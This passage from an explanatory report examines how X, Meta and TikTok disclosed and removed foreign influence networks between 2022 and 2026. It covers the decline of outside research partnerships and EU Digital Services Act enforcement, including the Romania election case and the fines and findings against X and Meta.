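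X kept removing networks in these years but rarely talked about it. Just before the 2024 US election, WUSF (2024) reported that X had taken down several accounts linked to Russia, one of which had posted a video of someone apparently destroying mail-in ballots from Pennsylvania. Two of the accounts' three videos had spread widely and were still up on other accounts. X also suspended the account of a registered Russian agent living in Australia. According to Cluley, an X executive told British members of parliament in early 2026 that Russia was the most active state manipulator on the site, followed by Iran and China. The ranking is of little use to outsiders without details of the networks behind it.

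X did add one public signal in November 2025, when it began showing the country where each account appears to be based. Users soon found self-described American patriots posting from other continents. The feature exposes careless operators, but it would probably not have exposed the Iranian network that Meta found connecting only through US and Canadian IP addresses.

### Fewer people to check

The Stanford Internet Observatory wound down in 2024. Its founding director, Stamos, had left in late 2023, and the university did not renew DiResta's contract the following summer. By then Stanford had spent heavily on lawyers because of lawsuits and congressional demands over the Observatory's election work. The university denied that it was closing the group because of outside pressure. Some of the research continued elsewhere at Stanford, but nobody took over the regular analyses of takedowns.

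On 14 August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see which were spreading fastest. Its replacement, the Content Library, has more data in some respects but requires users to apply for access and excludes most commercial newsrooms.

The US government also cut the units that had passed tips to platforms. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) lists the cuts. The FBI closed its task force on foreign influence early in Trump's second term. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence lost more than 500 people, about 30 percent of its workforce, between January and August 2025, then announced it would scale back its Foreign Malign Influence Center. The cybersecurity agency CISA lost about a third of its staff,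 reportedly including more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation in elections.

The Brennan Center, a policy institute that opposes the cuts, argues that they leave the government underprepared, but it doesn't identify an operation that anyone missed as a result. Facebook's announcements suggest that tips from law enforcement were rare. Facebook credited them in three of the 88 early removals for which outsiders have counted the leads, and at least one of the three came from Ukraine. Such tips may still matter, because intelligence agencies can learn who is paying for a network and platforms usually can't.

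### What X published in 2026

On 27 August 2026 X publicly disclosed a takedown for the first time in years. Crowdfund Insider's *China Bots Identified as Fomenting Dissent in the US on X* quotes the disclosure, which described a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which were posting in a way that could "manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". Those 200 accounts said that data centers were raising household electricity prices and straining the grid, and some of their posts included AI-generated cartoons of data-center operators enriching themselves.

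TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that X gave no details of the operators, the ties to China, the accounts' reach or what the other 199,800 were doing. In its statement, X wrote that it takes manipulation seriously and suspends accounts that break its authenticity policy, but it did not say how many of the 200,000 it had suspended.

In a second statement on 14 October, three weeks before the midterm elections, X said it had suspended 13,000 accounts after "proactive sweeps and investigations", and that the accounts had targeted politicians "across the political spectrum". Al Jazeera's report, carried in the Dominican Republic Post's *X suspends 13,000 accounts, alleging foreign influence ahead of US midterms* (2026), describes three suspected operations linked to Iran, Russia and China. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*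 (Sunil, 2026) adds that X did not say how many accounts were linked to each country.

The table compares these statements with Twitter's last release before Musk took over.

| | October 2022 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts reported | 1,955 | About 200,000 | About 13,000 |
| Networks | Six | One | Three |
| Apparent origin | Iran and China, three each | China | Iran, Russia and China |
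| Tweets given to researchers | 705,864 | None announced | None announced |

In 2022 the Observatory and DFRLab took six days to publish an analysis of what the accounts had said and how little attention they had drawn. In 2026 outsiders could check almost nothing about the 200 accounts, including how many people they had reached and whether some belonged to Americans who disliked data centers.

X's choice of what to highlight also deserves some suspicion. It described only 0.1 percent of the accounts, and those had criticized data centers. X belongs to the same corporate group as SpaceX and the AI company xAI, which runs large data centers. The finding may still be true. OpenAI had reported a similar operation in June, in which users who were probably Chinese wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and often asked for English output. But OpenAI also depends on data centers, and its report doesn't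 show that the accounts X found belonged to the same people.

The 200,000 Chinese bot accounts that X uncovered were less remarkable than the headlines suggested. Ichikawa and colleagues had already found that X suspended over 700,000 crude Chinese-language accounts active between 2024 and early 2026, which X did not announce as a takedown. Twitter had also disclosed Chinese networks of similar size. One, in 2020, had 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 that amplified them, according to Arthur Zhang's *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (2026) in the Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly hostile to the Chinese government.

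The same report quotes a much larger figure from X. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then the company's head of product, wrote that the Chinese government floods X's search results with pornography during political unrest to keep people in China from finding news. Asked how this could continue despite X's restrictions, Bier said that the operators had "a pool of 5–10 million accounts" registered before X tightened its sign-up rules. If the August bot farm came from that pool, X had found 2 to 4 percent of it. Bier gave the figure in an online exchange and didn't explain how he arrived at it, but platforms have rarely given public estimates of how many hostile accounts they had not removed.

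### Checking from the outside

Outside researchers could still find some accounts without X's help. On 30 October 2026, about two weeks after X's second statement, Graphika reported that accounts linked to Spamouflage were posing as American voters on X. *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026) describes one account that seemed to have replaced another that X had removed, and four others that had a history of Spamouflage activity and were now amplifying personas styled as Trump supporters.

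Another account had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture, but it had begun posting pro-China material and divisive content about the United States. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked the account or its owner had sold it. X's login records might quickly show which had happened. Under the old arrangement, a partner could at least have compared its findings with Twitter's list of the accounts it had linked to the operation.

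Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told the Associated Press that the network had "no chance" of tipping any real political conversation and was "famously bad at mimicking real Americans". He thinks it is better at harassing Chinese people abroad and drowning out views that Beijing dislikes, which fits Bier's account of the flooded search results. It also means that a statement about 200 accounts and American energy policy may have drawn attention away from the more harmful use.

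### Comra

Journalists have taken over part of the role that researchers used to play. Comra called itself an independent, "anti-imperialist" news outlet and gained more than 150,000 Instagram followers in about a year with footage of wars and protests, and reports from Cuba and Lebanon. *The new face of foreign influence* (Davis, 2026) describes how The Redoubt, a small reader-funded publication, found personnel and other ties between Comra and Russia, Iran and a group that the Russian mercenary organization Wagner had funded. The Redoubt gave its findings to Meta, Google and TikTok. Meta and Google suspended Comra in April 2026. TikTok first blocked it within the EU and then removed it everywhere.

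Comra blamed "Washington and Brussels" and accused the companies of censorship, but refused to say who ran it or paid for it, and then stopped publishing. The Redoubt's story appeared on 3 December, about eight months after the first suspensions, so no public scandal forced the companies to act. A reporter's evidence was enough to make them act, which is how Zhang, the Facebook whistleblower, said the system worked.

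Comra is hard to fit under a rule about behavior because it didn't need a crowd of fake accounts. It had a real brand, real footage and access to officials. It hid its backing, but ties to Russia and Iran don't prove that either government directed it. If Meta removed Comra because of those ties, the decision depended on who was speaking, which Facebook said in 2019 was not its test. TikTok said that Comra's content had broken EU regulations but would not identify which ones. EU law bans distributing material from Russian state media and other sanctioned bodies, so sanctions are one possible explanation.

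None of the twelve networks in Meta's August 2026 report matches Comra, which had more followers than nine of them. Comra apparently left Meta's platforms without an entry in the company's public record, and readers learned of this only when the journalists published.

Davis also drew on a Stanford analysis from September 2024 of African Stream, an outlet that the US government said Russia's RT secretly ran. Such analyses gave reporters known cases to compare with new ones, and reporters may have fewer of them without the Observatory.

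### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022. Its strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, a group that includes Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X, and began to bind the first of them in August 2023. The Act does not ban fake accounts or set a detection rate. It regulates how a company deals with risk, in several steps:

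1. At least once a year, the platform must assess the risks its service poses to elections and public debate, among other things, including how fake or automated use of the service adds to them.
2. It must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.
3. An independent auditor, whom the platform hires and pays, checks its compliance every year.
4. Researchers can request data to study the risks.
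5. The European Commission can demand documents, open formal proceedings and publish preliminary findings, to which the company may reply. If it confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

If a platform found ten of the 60 networks active on it before an election, it wouldn't automatically have broken the law. The Commission would have to show that the company misjudged the risk or that its measures were inadequate. To do that, it would need some idea of the 50 networks that nobody reported.

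The audits have been a weak check so far. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, write that auditors have mostly examined whether procedures exist. X received the only critical report of the first round and then changed auditors.

Alongside the Act, the EU has a voluntary code of conduct on disinformation, whose signatories publish regular reports. X left an earlier version in May 2023. The new duties may also have displaced some older disclosures. Meta cited its regulatory reporting when it stopped publishing threat reports every quarter, but Google, which is subject to the same law, still publishes its bulletin quarterly.

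### TikTok and Romania's 2024 election

The most direct test of the Act on fake accounts concerns Romania. Călin Georgescu, an independent far-right candidate whom few polls had shown as a contender, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024. Romanian authorities soon sent the Commission classified documents alleging that networks of bots had helped amplify massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok. In early December, Romania's president declassified intelligence documents that described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote. That month, the Constitutional Court annulled the election and the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok.

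In a report published in April 2025, TikTok said it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians during 2024. It had also removed more than 5,500 election-related items since late October (Hodea, 2026, *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*). TikTok removed those items under rules that include its ban on misinformation, so they are evidence about content, not fake accounts. The six networks are more relevant, but a count for the whole year doesn't show how many of them TikTok caught before people voted. It also can't be compared with the 25,000 accounts in the intelligence documents without knowing whether the networks included any of those accounts.

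On 8 October 2026, 22 months after the case opened, the Commission was still requesting evidence from TikTok and had made no finding. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was also looking at how TikTok had behaved during other European elections, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). The delay is frustrating for anyone who wants to know whether a court annulled an election for good reason. But the case is unusual because a public body can compel a platform to hand over internal evidence about a specific allegation of bots, a power DFRLab and the Observatory never had.

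The Commission has gone further against TikTok on a subject unrelated to Romania. On 6 November 2026 it made a preliminary finding that the "For You" feed draws users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

### The cases against X and Meta

X received the first fine under the EU's Digital Services Act, €120 million, in December 2025. The Commission found that X's blue ticks misled users about who had been verified, that its advertising records were not transparent enough, and that it had obstructed researchers. The blue ticks are relevant to fake accounts because a paid tick lends an impostor credibility, but X could have received the same fine even if the site had no fake accounts. When the Commission opened its case in December 2023, it also set out to examine whether X's measures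 against manipulation worked, but the fine did not address that.

X appealed in February 2026. On 24 September the US government asked to join the case on X's side, and the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine in court, according to Agence France-Presse's *L’Europe est «prête à défendre» son amende contre X, contestée par Washington* (2026). X had nevertheless begun to comply.

The European Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and reached its preliminary finding on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that millions of deceptive ads had generated billions of views in the EU, and that Meta lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts created to post such ads in bulk. It also says that the risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments.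 The Commission suggests advertiser verification as one remedy.

This could do more against influence networks than any case about disinformation. Meta has verified advertisers only where the law required it, and verifying all of them would also have obstructed SDA, the company behind Doppelganger. The largest possible fine, 6 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue, would be about $9.9 billion, more than the $7.9 billion in sales that Meta might lose each year through verification. But this comparison overstates the law's deterrent effect, because the lost sales would recur every year and the Commission may impose a much smaller fine or none.

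The table shows how far each case had come by early December 2026.

| Case | Opened | Latest stage | Bearing on fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, transparency | December 2023 | €120 million fine, under appeal | Paid ticks and researchers' access |
| TikTok, "For You" feed | February 2024 | Preliminary finding, November 2026 | None |
| Meta, scam ads | April 2024 | Preliminary finding, December 2026 | Fake accounts that post ads in bulk |
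| TikTok, Romania | December 2024 | Collecting evidence | Direct |
| X, Grok | January 2026 | Under investigation | None |

The last case concerns X's chatbot, Grok, which users had asked to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats the case as a test of the Act's duties on risk. Vergnolle asks, if regulators can't enforce the rules against sexual images of children, what anyone can expect where the harm is more contested. Coordinated networks are clearly a more contested area, since they are often hard to prove and the US government regards some European enforcement as an attack on American companies.

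### What researchers can now ask for

The Act gives researchers access to a platform's public data. Only researchers vetted by a national regulator can request its internal records.

In an action plan under the EU's Digital Services Act, X agreed to improve its screening of researchers' applications, give those eligible free access and drop the contract terms that bar them from collecting public posts automatically. The European Commission announced its approval on 16 July in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), although the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an audit will follow. Researchers may therefore get workable access, more than four years after the consortium's last release.

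Researchers' access to platform data may still leave out much of what people saw. Bekavac and Palmieri ran controlled test accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded every post the platforms showed them, and then requested the same posts through the official research tools. Meta's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35 percent of the Instagram posts. On TikTok, between 17.7 and 23.3 percent of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. The rate was roughly double for political content.

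The new tools mostly leave out the removed accounts that the old archives preserved, which is a serious gap for research on fake networks. Someone who tried to repeat the Observatory's work on the 2022 midterms through TikTok's research tool would find the relevant posts gone. Meta is a partial exception, because its Content Library includes an archive of removed networks for researchers it approves.

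The second route could change more, because internal records might include the devices, login addresses and payment cards that link accounts. With these, a researcher could in principle estimate how many networks a platform misses or check an attribution. The European Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025. By 19 May 2026 national regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to its *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most applicants wanted to study illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. Platforms can ask a regulator to amend a request that would endanger their security or trade secrets, and Meta already keeps secret how it links accounts.

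### Whether removals followed

In the NATO center's experiments, the best available test, X removed more bought engagement in 2025 than Twitter had in 2020, even though fewer people could check its enforcement by then. It also removed more than any other platform tested.

Several things other than secrecy could explain this. The fee for data also applied to people who ran cheap bots through the same interface, and Musk cited bot abuse as a reason for it. Pote and colleagues had found state-backed operators using that interface on a large scale before 2021. The tighter sign-up rules that Bier mentioned would hurt sellers too. X also has a commercial reason to remove fake engagement now that it pays some users for attention. This kind of scrutiny also never stopped, because the center doesn't need X's permission to buy likes and count how many remain.

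The loss of outside partners should matter for policing covert personas, but the evidence there is thinner and mixed. X left most of the 90 accounts that Meta had named in place for three months, until the Washington Post wrote about them, which suggests it had too few investigators. But Twitter, with many more staff and an open archive, had delayed acting on the Indian Army's Kashmir network for over a year. X's removal rate for Operation Overload's posts rose from 20 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 73 percent in the second, while it was publishing nothing about takedowns. Nobody ran the same test on covert networks before and after October 2022, so we can't establish whether enforcement declined or improved.

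It is also hard to tell whether the European duties improved enforcement. The NATO center found that platforms removed an average of 13 percent of fake accounts in 2024, a year after the Digital Services Act began to apply, slightly less than in 2022. Removal jumped in 2025, which could be a delayed effect of the Act. But VKontakte, a Russian platform outside the Act's strictest rules, also improved sharply that year, and its removal of bought engagement rose by more than Facebook's or Instagram's. Something else, perhaps better detection software or less careful sellers, must account for at least part of the change. A fairer test of the law would be to buy identical engagement, on the same platforms in the same week, for accounts registered inside and outside the EU.
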